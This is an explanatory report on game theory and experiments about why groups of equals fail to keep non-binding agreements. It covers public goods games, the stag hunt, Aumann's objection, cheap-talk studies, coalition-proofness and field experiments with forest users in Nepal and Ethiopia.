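# Why groups of equals often fail to carry out what they agreed

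## What separates agreeing from carrying out?

A non-binding agreement is one that no outside authority enforces, so each member can still act otherwise. Governments make such agreements when they promise one another to cut emissions, and so do firms that secretly fix prices, since a cartel cannot take a disloyal member to court. Researchers study these agreements using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose, and experiments in which people play games for money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran an early experiment of this kind in 1950. They doubted that players would settle on the outcome that theory predicted, so they persuaded two colleagues to play one game a hundred times with no possibility of a binding agreement.

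In this report, the members of a group are equals if none of them can command another. They may still differ in wealth, skill, or what they gain from a shared project. A farmer with twice as much land as her neighbours is their equal if she cannot give them orders.

Suppose four farmers draw water from one channel and agree that each will put 20 hours into repairing it. Three do the work. The fourth spends the hours on her own fields and takes water from the repaired channel like everyone else. She has defected, which here means doing less than she agreed to, or doing something else instead.

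### What each member stands to gain

Experimenters study cases like this with the public goods game. In the version that Pfattheicher and Keller (2014), in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, used, each of four players receives 20 units of money and decides how many to put into a shared account. The experimenter multiplies the account by 1.6 and divides it equally, so every unit contributed pays 0.4 to each player, whoever put it in. A player therefore earns

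20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions.

If all four contribute everything, each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player contributes nothing and the others contribute everything, she keeps her 20 and collects 0.4 × 60 = 24, for a total of 44, while the other three earn 24 each. The table gives one player's earnings in every case where each of the others contributes all or nothing.

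| Other players who contribute 20 | Earnings from contributing 20 | Earnings from contributing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 44 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 0 | 8 | 20 |

The gap is 12 in every row because a player who puts in 20 gets 8 of it back, whatever the others do. The group as a whole gets 32. This makes the game a social dilemma, which *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) defines as a situation where each individual earns more by defecting, whatever the others do, yet everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect. One example in the paper is Eugene, Oregon, where the city asked residents to cycle or walk during pollution alerts. Each resident did better by driving, because one car adds almost nothing to the smog, but they all breathed worse air when everybody drove.

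Game theorists describe the farmers' trouble with the concept of a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no one gains by changing their own choice alone. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, offer an announcement test, which a set of choices passes if nobody would want to reconsider after all players announced their choices at the same moment. If all four players announced "I will contribute 20," they would fail the test, since each could then gain 12 by switching to nothing. They would pass only if all four announced "I will contribute nothing." A court that fined every defector 13 units would reverse the result, because the fine would exceed the gain from defecting. Holt and Roth write that without a court or some substitute for one, only agreements on an equilibrium are sustainable. Theorists have disagreed about whether an agreement that passes the test will in fact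 enforce itself.

Some agreements fail even though nobody gains by breaking them. In a variant of the farmers' case, the channel carries no water until all four have repaired their stretch. Each earns 32 if all contribute 20, and otherwise the contributors lose what they put in. A farmer who expects the other three to work prefers to work as well, since she would earn 32 instead of 20. If she expects even one of them to stay away, she prefers to stay away and keep her 20. Everyone contributing is an equilibrium, and so is no one contributing. A game with several equilibria, in which players gain by settling on the same one, is a coordination game. Here the purpose of an agreement is to let each farmer know what to expect of the rest.

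Whether a game is a social dilemma or a coordination game depends on what the players want, which includes more than money. Dawes remarks that few people would choose $500 for themselves and nothing for a friend over $498 each. If enough members of a group care about the others' earnings, or about treating them fairly, a game that is a social dilemma in money can be a coordination game in their actual preferences. In *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, Reuben and Riedl make this point about public goods games in general. They add that theories of such preferences allow so many equilibria that they do little to predict which one a group will reach.

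### Agreement, adherence and result

A group can fail at three stages. It may never reach an agreement. If it does, individual members may not adhere to it. Whether the group still gets the result it wanted depends on how much adherence the undertaking needs.

Doing well at one stage can mean doing worse at another. Dannenberg (2016), in *Non-binding agreements in public goods experiments*, compared agreements on full contribution with agreements on a lower minimum. When players could not punish one another, agreements on a lower minimum worked better because groups were more likely to form and keep them. Groups did form agreements on full contribution at the start of the game, but some members then failed to comply.

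Adherence can be measured for each member or for the whole group, and the two rates can differ widely. If each of four members adheres with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, the chance that all four do so is 66%. In a group of ten it is 35%. But independence is a strong assumption. If the same circumstances make all four members adhere or defect together, the group keeps its agreement 90% of the time. If no two of them ever defect on the same occasion, it does so only 60% of the time. Where members can watch one another over several rounds, their choices are certainly linked. Kurzban et al. (2001) argue that players do not want to contribute much more than the average, so those above it cut back while those at or below it don't change, and contributions spiral down towards zero. If so, one early defection can lead to others.

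*Is Voting for a Cartel a Sign of Cooperativeness?* (2021) reports a price-fixing experiment in which players in groups of three each picked a number from 1 to 50. The player with the lowest number earned that many points and the others earned nothing, with ties shared. Before playing, the members could vote by majority for a non-binding agreement that all would pick 50. When an agreement was in force, 170 of 362 participants (47%) picked 50. Participants decided alone and the experimenter put the groups together afterwards, so it is fair to assume that their choices were independent. On that assumption, all three members would keep the agreement in only about 16% of the groups that voted for one. Even so, the agreement raised the average number picked from 23 to 41.

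The damage done by a defection depends on the undertaking. In the ordinary public goods game, if one of four players defects, the group earns a total of 116, compared with 128 if all contribute and 80 if none does, so it still gets three-quarters of the possible gain. Where the channel needs all four farmers, one defection leaves the group with a total of 20 units, less than if nobody had contributed, because the other three lose everything they put in.

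### Four reasons for failure

When a member defects, the bare fact is compatible with at least four explanations, and they call for different remedies.

People may break an agreement simply because they gain by it. Defecting earns 12 units in the farmers' game, and people do respond to such incentives. In Reuben and Riedl's experiment, groups of three identical players who had no agreement and could not punish one another contributed on average 4.2 of their 20 points over ten rounds, and 2.2 over the last five.

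Members may also doubt one another. A farmer who would gladly work if the others did may stay at home because she does not want to be the only one digging. *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (Dawes, Orbell and colleagues, 1986) distinguishes this fear of being "suckered", or losing a contribution to an effort that fails, from the hope of riding free on one that succeeds. *Cooperation in PD Games*, an experiment on four versions of the prisoner's dilemma (the two-player social dilemma), found that payoff measures of "fear" and "greed" both helped to predict what people chose. The ordinary public goods game does not separate the two motives well. A player gains 12 by exploiting three contributors (44 − 32) and loses 12 by being the only contributor (20 − 8), so either motive could explain why a player gives nothing. Refunding contributors whenever the effort fails would remove the fear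 but leave the temptation to ride free.

People who are willing to keep an agreement can still break it because they doubt that the others will keep it. Suppose a member of a group of four would pay 15 units to avoid the guilt of defecting when the other three had all contributed, but would feel no guilt if any of them had defected. Contributing costs her 12 units, so she contributes only if she puts the chance that all three others will contribute above 12/15, or 80%. If she thinks each of them is 90% likely to contribute, the chance that all three will is only 73%, so she defects. Four members with these feelings and beliefs would all defect, although each would rather keep the agreement if the others did.

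Some evidence suggests that people are too pessimistic about how much others will contribute. In *Collective agreements and social norms in impure public goods provision*, Nainggolan, Oude Lansink and colleagues had 141 Greek and Italian farmers and foresters decide how much of a 50-ton stock to sell to a shared biorefinery, which rewarded sellers only if the group delivered at least 30% of its total. Before the first round, participants expected an average contribution of 17.6 tons. The actual average was close to 30 tons over the first five rounds, which they played without any agreement. The researchers did not pay participants for accurate guesses, so the size of the gap is somewhat uncertain.

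A third possibility is that the outcome seems unfair. Suppose three of the farmers contribute 10 each and persuade the fourth to contribute 20. The account then holds 50 and pays everyone 20, so the three earn 30 each and she earns 20, which is what she would have earned with no agreement. She would gain 12 by defecting, the same as she would gain by defecting from the equal agreement. Because the gain is the same, an experimenter can rule out the money at stake as the reason if people in her position defect more often than people who accepted equal terms. They might still be defecting because they suspect the other three will cheat them again.

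Finally, the agreement may have been insincere or unclear from the start. A player loses nothing by saying "I will contribute" and gains 8 units for every player this persuades to contribute 20. *The Value of Non-Binding Announcements in Public Goods Experiments* (2004) acknowledges this incentive to overstate but argues that announcements still raise cooperation. Under majority voting, the agreement also covers members who never assented to it. In the price-fixing experiment, 116 of the 183 participants who voted for the agreement kept it, compared with 54 of the 179 who voted against it. The two groups had picked similar numbers in an earlier game without agreements, so the difference does not seem to arise because supporters were more cooperative in general. It is unclear why the other 67 supporters broke the agreement. Some may have voted yes to undercut partners who believed them, since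 a player who picks 49 against two 50s earns 49 points instead of about 17. Others may have meant their vote but then stopped trusting the other players to keep the agreement.

### Equality, equity and efficiency

Lack of clarity is a particular danger when an agreement appeals to fairness, because fairness can mean several things. Equality, as a standard for outcomes, gives every member the same final earnings. Equity gives members shares in proportion to some claim, such as what they put in, what they own or how much they benefit. Efficiency makes the group's total earnings as large as possible. (Economists also call an outcome efficient, in a sense named after Vilfredo Pareto, when no one can gain unless someone else loses. Reuben and Riedl set that sense aside and count total earnings.)

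Among the four identical farmers these standards never conflict, since full contribution by everyone satisfies all of them. They come apart once members differ. In one of Reuben and Riedl's group types, three players have 20 points each, but a contributed point pays 0.75 to one of them, the high-benefit player, and 0.5 to each of the other two. The standards then recommend different plans:

| Standard | Contributions (high-benefit player, then the others) | Earnings | Total |
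|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 20, 20, 20 | 45, 30, 30 | 105 |
| Equity, in proportion to benefit | 20, 13.3, 13.3 | 35, 30, 30 | 95 |
| Equality of earnings | 20, 10, 10 | 30, 30, 30 | 90 |

The two low-benefit players earn 30 under every plan, and only the third player's earnings change. Insisting on equality therefore means asking the group to give up 15 points that would otherwise go to that player. Another option, equal contributions, is the same as the efficient plan as long as everyone gives the maximum.

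Reuben and Riedl asked 225 students, who took no part in the experiment and had no money at stake, to judge as neutral arbitrators what each group member ought to contribute. When members were identical, 59% said everyone should contribute the maximum, compared with 31% when members benefited unequally. The researchers then asked what two members should give if the third gave less than the maximum, which ruled out the efficient outcome. With identical members, 74% of the answers matched equal contributions. With unequal benefits, 29% matched equal earnings, 24% matched contributions in proportion to benefit, 16% matched equal contributions, and 31% fitted none of these rules. If three members with unequal benefits agreed only that each would contribute a fair amount, they could each have a different sum in mind and later accuse the others of breaking their word.

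## When does an agreement enforce itself?

An agreement is self-enforcing if each member wants to keep it when she expects the others to, and if announcing it gives her reason to expect that they will. Van Damme (2002) argues in *Strategic Equilibrium* that such an agreement has to be a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise some member would gain by breaking it and the others could foresee that she would. Farrell and Rabin (1996) note in *Cheap Talk* that some economists went further and assumed that players who can talk will settle on an equilibrium that they could not all improve on by moving to another. On this standard view, no court is needed because the agreement lets each player know what the others will do.

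Game theorists already knew of exceptions that involve threats. Suppose a farmer agrees to repair the whole channel because her neighbour says he will otherwise flood both their fields. The plan passes the announcement test, since she would rather dig than be flooded, and he doesn't have to carry out his threat if she digs. But if she refused, he would gain nothing by flooding the fields and would damage his own, so he would not do it, and she can safely refuse. *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (van Damme, 1991) traces the remedy to Reinhard Selten, who in 1965 required a plan to remain an equilibrium in every part of the game that players might reach, even after someone has departed from the plan.

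### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised a different objection in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), and it applies even where nobody makes a threat. In Farrell and Rabin's telling, two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, decide separately whether to hunt stag or rabbits. Each gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets nothing, and the other, who has the rabbits to herself, gets 8. Both hunting stag and both hunting rabbits are equilibria, but both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium.

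Suppose Artemis and Calliope agree to hunt stag. Artemis wants Calliope to hunt stag whatever Artemis herself plans to do. If Calliope hunts stag instead of rabbits, Artemis's payoff rises from 0 to 9 if she hunts stag too, and from 7 to 8 if she hunts rabbits. Artemis will therefore say "I will hunt stag" in either case, and Calliope, who can work this out, learns nothing from hearing it. Aumann concluded that the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do" and is not self-enforcing.

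If talk changes nothing, the hunters keep their earlier expectations. Let *p* be the probability Calliope assigns to Artemis hunting stag. Calliope gets 9*p* on average from hunting stag and 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) from hunting rabbits, so she should hunt stag only if *p* is above 7/8. If she starts at 50%, a promise would have to raise her confidence to 87.5%. It could do so if everyone who meant to hunt stag said so and six out of seven of those who meant to hunt rabbits admitted it. But those who mean to hunt rabbits have a reason to hide it, because they get 8 instead of 7 if the other hunter goes for stag.

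The argument persuaded John Harsanyi, who with Selten had held that rational players choose the equilibrium that is better for everyone. According to *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), Harsanyi later gave up that criterion and relied on risk dominance alone. Hunting rabbits is the risk-dominant choice here because, in a symmetric game with two players and two choices, the risk-dominant choice is the one that does better against a partner equally likely to make either choice.

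### Why a listener might still believe the promise

Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties of a statement about what the speaker will do. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once she thought the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if she wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because Artemis gets 9 by joining Calliope and 8 by letting her down, but it is not self-signalling. Lo (2007) writes in *Language and Coordination Games* that Joseph Farrell thought a self-committing statement deserved belief, while Aumann thought it also had to be self-signalling.

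The farmers' cases differ in the same respects. In the ordinary public goods game, "I will contribute" is not even self-committing, since a farmer gains 12 by defecting even if the others believe her. The promise is self-committing when the channel carries no water until all four have repaired it. In that case, a farmer who stays at home keeps her 20 units whatever the others do, so she has nothing to gain by misleading them. If a half-repaired channel carried some water to her fields, she would gain by persuading the others to dig while she stayed at home, and Aumann's objection would apply.

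Two firms considering a cartel may each prefer to restrict output as long as the other does, if they expect to deal with each other for years and fear losing future profits. But Farrell and Rabin point out that each firm wants its rival to cut output whether or not it plans to do the same, so an invitation to collude is not self-signalling.

Farrell and Rabin accept the logic of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would still do a lot to get the hunters to hunt stag. They argue that a listener starts from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then asks why the speaker would want her to believe it. If Artemis expects Calliope to believe her, her best choice is to hunt stag, which makes Calliope's belief correct. If Artemis expects disbelief, she hunts rabbits, which makes the disbelief correct too. Charness concludes that both views are internally consistent. Logic alone does not determine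 which of them describes a given group.

Ellingsen and Östling's *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* shows how players could come to believe each other's announcements. The model begins with an imaginary player who chooses at random and, having no reason to lie, announces her choice truthfully. A listener who thinks she faces such a player hunts stag on hearing "stag". A speaker who thinks one step further expects to meet this trusting listener, so she announces stag and hunts it, because she gets 9 from joining the stag hunt and only 8 from hunting hare. Any two players who reason at least that far end up hunting stag. The result depends on the assumption that people tell the truth when they gain nothing by lying, and without that assumption talk has no effect in the model.

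### Three games with slightly different payoffs

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested Aumann's argument on 160 people at the University of Manchester. The participants played one of two games for money, and half of them could announce their intended choices first. They played ten rounds, each with a new partner, so they had no reason to keep an agreement for the sake of a partner's future cooperation. In the sessions with announcements, both players completed the sentence "I intend to choose ..." on a computer at the same time, saw each other's announcement and then chose. The instructions made clear that announcements were not binding. The researchers later ran two more sessions with a third game, one with announcements and one without.

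The choices were Red and Blue, and the games differ only in what Blue pays.

| One player's points | Game I | Game II | Game III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, and partner chooses Red | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| Red, and partner chooses Blue | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue, and partner chooses Red | 800 | 900 | 700 |
| Blue, and partner chooses Blue | 800 | 700 | 900 |

Each game has an equilibrium in which both players choose Red and another in which both choose Blue. A player who breaks an agreement on Red while her partner keeps it earns less than the 1000 points she would get by keeping it, so she isn't tempted as the farmers are in the ordinary public goods game. The games differ in what a player who intends to choose Blue wants her partner to do. In Game I she doesn't care, but in Game II she wants him to choose Red, as in Aumann's example, because that raises her points from 700 to 900. In Game III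 she wants him to choose Blue, so she has a reason to announce her intention truthfully.

The payoffs also determine how sure a player must be of her partner before Red is worth the risk. If she thinks he will choose Red with probability *p*, Red gives her 1000*p* on average. Blue gives her:

- 800 in Game I, so Red is better if *p* is above 0.8;
- 900*p* + 700(1 − *p*) in Game II, so Red is better if *p* is above 0.875;
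- 700*p* + 900(1 − *p*) in Game III, so Red is better if *p* is above 0.75.

Without talk, most pairs in Games I and II ended up on Blue, and only 2% in Game I and 5.5% in Game II reached Red-Red. The next table shows the results from the sessions with talk. An agreement here means that both players announced the same colour.

| With talk | Game I | Game II | Game III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcements of Red | 85.5% | 81% | 51.5% |
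| Agreements on Red | 148 | 130 | 25 |
| Agreements on Red that both players kept | 137 (93%) | 32 (25%) | 18 (72%) |
| Agreements on Blue that both players kept | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 21 of 22 |
| All pairs that reached Red-Red | 70% | 18.5% | 19% |

After agreeing on Red, players chose it 96% of the time in Game I and 50% of the time in Game II. In Game II, talk raised Red's share of all choices from 19% to 42%. But it also raised the share of pairs who chose different colours, from 27% to 47%, and one player in each such pair earned nothing. Average earnings in Game II therefore fell slightly with talk, from about 649 points a round to 638, while in Game I they rose from 684 to 886.

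Game II requires slightly more confidence than Game I, 0.875 instead of 0.8, but this difference alone cannot account for the collapse. Without talk, people played the two games almost identically, choosing Red 17% of the time in Game I and 19% in Game II. If players in Game II had expected their partners to choose Red 96% of the time, as players in Game I did after agreeing, they would have kept the agreement, because Red would have earned them about 963 points on average and Blue about 893. The games differed in how people behaved once they had agreed. In Game II only half of them chose Red, so Red earned 496 points on average and Blue 799, and those who distrusted their partners were right to do so.

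A small difference in the threshold might still have started the distrust. Someone who is 85% sure of her partner keeps an agreement in Game I but breaks it in Game II, and the partners she lets down may trust the next person less. The 130 agreements in Game II are not independent, because they all came from 40 people who kept meeting new partners. But the pattern appeared in both of Clark and colleagues' sessions, in 1994 and 1996. Ellingsen and Östling's basic model does not explain the pattern, because its players reason the same way in Games I and II.

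Aumann's claim that the agreement conveys no information is too strong, given these results. In Game II, players whose partner had announced Red chose Red 50% of the time if they had announced it themselves and 30% of the time if they had announced Blue. A player's announcement was therefore some evidence of what they would do, but far too weak to justify 87.5% confidence.

In Game III people mostly meant what they announced, which helped them coordinate, yet 60% of pairs settled on Blue, the lower-paying equilibrium. One reason is that Blue-Blue pays 900 points, only 100 less than Red-Red. Another is that agreements on Red were less reliable than agreements on Blue. After an agreement on Red, a partner chose Red 84% of the time, so a player who kept the agreement earned 840 on average, compared with about 895 after an agreement on Blue. Including cases where the announcements did not match,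 a player who announced Blue and then chose well could expect about 880 points, against 856 for one who announced Red. The share of Red announcements fell from 65% in the first round to 45% in the last. Clark and colleagues calculate that announcing Red would have paid better if Blue-Blue had been worth less than about 850 points.

### Does it matter whether people speak before they decide?

Farrell suggested in 1988 that Aumann's argument is compelling if a player decides what to do before choosing her message, but much less clear if she sends the message first and decides afterwards. Charness tested this in an experiment with 252 participants in Barcelona. Only one player in each pair sent a message, by marking a paper form. The games had the structure of Aumann's example, so a sender who planned to make the safe choice still gained if her partner made the risky one.

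When senders wrote the message before choosing, 95% of them announced the risky choice, which was best for both players if both made it. Both then made it in 282 of 315 cases (90%), compared with 16% among pairs who could not send messages. Charness used three sets of payoffs, which required a player to be at least 67%, 86% or 87.5% sure that her partner would make the risky choice before making it herself. Both players made it 84%, 88% and 86% of the time, respectively. This is further evidence that once people trust a message, how sure they need to be matters little by itself.

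Putting a promise in writing did not by itself make people keep it. When Charness replaced the game with a prisoner's dilemma, 71 of 90 senders announced that they would cooperate, but only 7 of those 71 did.

In another version the sender recorded her choice before writing the message, and the receiver knew this. Most senders still announced the risky choice, but only 57% of those announcements were true, and both players made that choice in 68 of 147 cases (46%). Charness had divided the participants into groups of six who played only among themselves. Of the six groups in this version, two made the risky choice almost every time, two soon abandoned it and two remained mixed. Under the same payoffs and rules, some groups thus sustained trust and others distrust, as one would expect if each tends to confirm itself.

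With only six groups, a cautious test that treats each group as one observation detects a difference between speaking first and deciding first (p = 0.05), but not between deciding first and having no messages. The wording of the messages also changed with the order. Senders who spoke first wrote "I intend to play", while those who had already decided wrote "I indicate that my play is".

The order of speaking and choosing cannot explain why Charness and Clark and colleagues got such different results, because Clark and colleagues' players in Manchester also spoke before they chose. When Charness ran Game II with its original payoffs and one sender in each pair, all 120 senders announced Red and 101 pairs reached Red-Red. In Manchester, both players in each pair had sent messages at the same time, they had used computers instead of paper, and they came from a different population. Charness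 could not determine which of these differences caused the gap in results.

Other experiments give conflicting results on whether one speaker is better than two. In *Communication in coordination games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross used the payoffs of Game I and found that 53% of pairs reached the better equilibrium when one player spoke and about 90% when both did. Ellingsen and Östling cite a later experiment by Burton, Loomes and Sefton, with somewhat different payoffs, in which 52% of pairs reached it with one speaker and 34% with two.

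### Agreements that a subgroup can break

In a group of three or more, some members can also agree among themselves to defect together. A Nash equilibrium ensures only that no member gains by defecting alone, so Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston consider it necessary but not sufficient for self-enforcement (*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, 1987).

Suppose three farmers agree to repair a main channel, which will earn each of them 30. A farmer who leaves to dig a side channel alone earns 20, so nobody wants to leave by herself. But if two leave and dig it together, they earn 36 each, while the third earns 5. If one of the two then went back to the main channel, she would earn only 25. The pair can therefore break the original agreement and rely on each other to keep the new one.

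Aumann proposed a strict test in 1959, which an agreement passes only if no subgroup, including the whole group, can gain by changing its plans together. Moreno and Wooders (1996) explain that this is too strict, because an agreement can fail the test over a joint defection that the defectors themselves would have reason to abandon. In the ordinary public goods game, for example, the equilibrium in which nobody contributes fails because all four farmers would gain by switching together to full contribution, even though each of them would then gain by breaking the new plan.

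Bernheim and colleagues count a joint defection only if the defectors would stick to it, meaning that no smaller group of them could gain by a further defection that would itself hold. They call an efficient agreement coalition-proof if it withstands every such joint defection. The farmers' agreement on the main channel is not coalition-proof, because neither of the two who leave would have a reason to then abandon the other. The danger is greatest when members can talk in private. If the two farmers had to plan their side channel in front of the third, she could change her own plans before they left.

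## How often do groups keep agreements that it pays to break?

Hunters who agree to hunt stag have a reason to keep their word if they trust each other. In a social dilemma trust is not enough, because a selfish member gains by defecting even if she is sure that everyone else will contribute. Playing several rounds does not change this if everyone knows which round is the last. *Not Just Babble* (Bochet and Putterman, 2004) points out that a plan to cooperate for as long as the others do then fails, starting with the last round. Nobody gains by contributing in that round, so nobody can earn later cooperation by contributing in the round before, and so on back to the first. If all the players were selfish and knew this about one another, they would break every agreement.

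Real players keep some agreements that it pays to break, but how often they do so varies widely. *Predicting Dishonesty When the Stakes Are High* reports a trust game in which one person decided how much of $120 to send to a partner, who then decided how much to return. The two first spoke face to face, and almost everyone promised to cooperate. Of the 75 people who moved first, 23 (31%) broke their word, as did 21 (28%) of those who moved second. Defection was more common in the price-fixing experiment, where about half broke the agreement, and in Charness's prisoner's dilemma, where nine in ten of those who had announced cooperation defected.

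### Forest users in Nepal and Ethiopia

Most of this evidence comes from strangers. In *The Effect of Nonbinding Agreements on Cooperation among Forest User Groups*, Dannenberg and Martinsson (2015) asked whether agreements have more effect among people who depend on one another in daily life. They recruited 111 villagers in Nepal and 123 in Ethiopia who managed forests with their neighbours. The villagers in each session knew one another but played in anonymous groups of three. Each received 100 rupees or 10 birr, and every unit contributed paid 0.5 units to each member of the group.

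The villagers first played one round without an agreement. The researchers then reshuffled the groups and asked each person whether she would contribute everything if the other two agreed to do the same. The agreement took effect only if all three said yes, and nobody enforced it. Participants also announced what they would contribute if no agreement formed. Before making their choice, they learned what the others had said.

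When groups could make an agreement, average contributions in Nepal hardly changed, going from 61.7% of the endowment to 61.1%. In Ethiopia they rose from 43.6% to 49.9%. The next table separates participants by how they voted and whether their group reached an agreement.

| Vote and outcome | Nepal: share of participants | Nepal: contribution before → after | Ethiopia: share of participants | Ethiopia: contribution before → after |
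|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, agreement formed | 18.9% | 66.9% → 67.1% | 58.5% | 45.7% → 53.7% |
| Yes, no agreement | 39.6% | 66.7% → 69.4% | 25.2% | 43.5% → 50.3% |
| No | 41.4% | 54.6% → 50.3% | 16.3% | 36.0% → 36.0% |

People who voted yes contributed more than people who voted no even in the first game, before anyone had mentioned an agreement. Comparing groups that have an agreement with groups that lack one would therefore overstate the agreement's effect. The first two rows offer a better comparison because everyone in them was willing to agree. In Ethiopia, contributions rose by 8.0 points where an agreement formed and by 6.8 where it did not. In Nepal, they rose by 0.2 points with an agreement and 2.7 without one. Reaching an agreement seems to have added very little, although the people in the second row had at least heard one another's announcements.

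Few people fully kept their agreement, at least in Ethiopia. About 72 people there had agreed to contribute everything, but only about 8 of all the Ethiopian participants did so in that game. So at most 11% of those who had agreed kept their word, although they gave more than half of their money on average. Before they knew whether an agreement had formed, 62.5% of them had guessed that both other members of their group would contribute at least as much as they had announced.

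Dannenberg and Martinsson attribute the weak effect mainly to the fact that villagers already cooperated a lot without an agreement, which they suggest may come from the villagers' shared history and collectivist culture. This explanation fits Nepal better than Ethiopia. Contributions in Ethiopia started at 43.6%, below the starting level of more than half that Bochet and Putterman report as typical in experiments of this kind, so they had plenty of room to rise. Many villagers may have had a fixed idea of how much it was right to give, since more than a third in each country contributed exactly the same amount in both games.

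### How an agreement unravels

A group that meets repeatedly can learn whether its members keep their word. Bochet and Putterman studied this with students who played ten rounds of a game in groups of four. The game had the same returns as the farmers' game, and each student started every round with 10 experimental dollars. In some groups, members could announce possible contributions as numbers on a screen, and revise them for up to 90 seconds, before making their real choices.

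On average, the announcements made no difference to contributions, which declined with or without them. But they widened the differences between groups. The three most cooperative of the eleven groups with announcements contributed more than the top three of the twelve groups without them in nine of the ten rounds. The three least cooperative groups with announcements contributed less than the bottom three without them, also in nine rounds.

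Groups that were more honest early on tended to contribute more later. For each dollar by which contributions fell short of announcements in the first four rounds, average contributions in rounds five to nine were 95 cents lower. When players could also choose the sentence "I promise to contribute", followed by an amount, each dollar of broken promises was associated with a further drop of $1.77. Both estimates include groups whose members could punish one another. The broken promises may not have caused all of this, since a group with several selfish members would lie more at the start and contribute less later anyway.

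Still, one defector can do a lot of damage if the others are conditional cooperators, people who do their part as long as they expect enough others to do theirs. Suppose the four farmers agree to contribute 20 each in every round. Three keep the agreement in round one, and after that each contributes the average of what the other three gave in the previous round. The fourth never contributes.

| Round | Contribution of each of the three | Earnings of each of the three | Earnings of the defector |
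|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 22.7 | 36 |
| 3 | 8.9 | 21.8 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 21.2 | 27.1 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 20.8 | 24.7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 20.1 | 20.6 |

After the first round, each of the three sees contributions of 20, 20 and 0 from the rest of the group and cuts her own to the average, 13.3. In the second round she sees 13.3, 13.3 and 0, and cuts to 8.9. The three would have stopped at 13.3 if they were reacting only to the defector. Most of the decline comes from willing contributors reacting to one another. They can't withhold money from the defector alone, so every cut also hurts the members who kept their word.

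If the other three had tolerated her defection and kept contributing 20, each would have earned 240 over the ten rounds, compared with about 212 when the agreement breaks down. The defector also does worse, earning about 271 instead of the 320 she would have earned if all four had kept the agreement. If she had understood how the others would react, her best plan would have been to contribute fully for eight rounds and defect in the last two, for a total of 336. Reasoning backwards from the last round fails here because the other three are not selfish, and a selfish member gains by keeping them cooperating for a while.

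Some evidence fits this account of the decline. According to *Super-Nash Performance* (2019), experimenters have repeatedly found that contributions recover when a group starts the game again. A fresh start should not restore contributions if they had fallen only because players had learned that free-riding pays. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), Wang, Song and colleagues had people exchange messages before playing prisoner's dilemmas with other people or with AI agents. When both players were human, the best predictor of how often someone cooperated was how much she believed the other participants cooperated, ahead of how trustworthy her partners had seemed. The researchers asked about these beliefs after the games, however, so some people may have inferred others' behavior from their own.

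Cooperation does not always decline, even where one might expect it to. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025), residents of 134 Honduran villages played ten rounds in fixed groups of five, choosing their contributions privately. Some groups settled into lasting high cooperation and others into lasting low cooperation. If players respond to one another as the farmers do, either a good or a bad start can sustain itself.

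Promises seem to increase cooperation more at the start than later on. In *Binding Contracts, Non-Binding Promises and Social Feedback* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2020), groups of five played ten rounds, and in each round every member divided 100 units between two investments. One paid 5%. The other paid 35% but cost every member of the group 2% of the amount invested, and these costs accumulated from round to round, like damage to a shared resource. Players who promised to stick to the harmless investment cooperated more at first, then cut back as the game went on. Lost trust may not be the only reason. In the last round, moving all 100 units to the harmful investment earned a player 28 more and cost the other four 2 each, so breaking the promise then raised the group's total.

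### Asking for everything or for a minimum

If a single breach can set off a decline, a group might do better with an agreement that fewer members want to break. That would help explain why agreements on a minimum outperformed agreements on full contribution in Dannenberg's experiment when members could not punish one another. Letting groups make a full-contribution agreement did not raise cooperation overall. Groups that formed one at the start did better than groups that failed to, but after some members broke it, the groups gradually stopped cooperating and stopped making new agreements.

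The farmers' game shows why a modest agreement can be easier to keep. Suppose the farmers agree on 10 each instead of 20. If all of them comply, each earns 26, compared with 32 under the ambitious agreement. The gain from defecting falls from 12 to 6, and so does the loss to a farmer who ends up contributing alone. Someone who would give up 8 units to avoid breaking her word therefore keeps the modest agreement and breaks the ambitious one. This assumes that her guilt about breaking a promise does not grow in proportion to the size of the promise. If it did, the ambitious agreement would double both the temptation and the guilt, and she would treat the two agreements alike.

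The lower demand also changes what counts as a breach. A farmer who contributes 15 breaks an agreement to contribute 20 but exceeds an agreement to contribute 10. Some of the difference in how often groups keep the two kinds of agreement therefore comes from how a breach is defined. That definition can still affect behaviour, because members who see no breach have less reason to cut their own contributions.

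A modest agreement earns each farmer 6 units less per round than an ambitious one that everyone keeps. Over ten rounds, a modest agreement that holds throughout earns each farmer 260 units. An ambitious agreement that holds at first and then collapses completely has to last more than five rounds to earn more than that.

Dannenberg found the opposite ranking when members could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Agreements to contribute the full amount then did better than agreements on a minimum and led to very high cooperation. They set a common standard of behaviour, and the threat of punishment deterred members from falling short of it.

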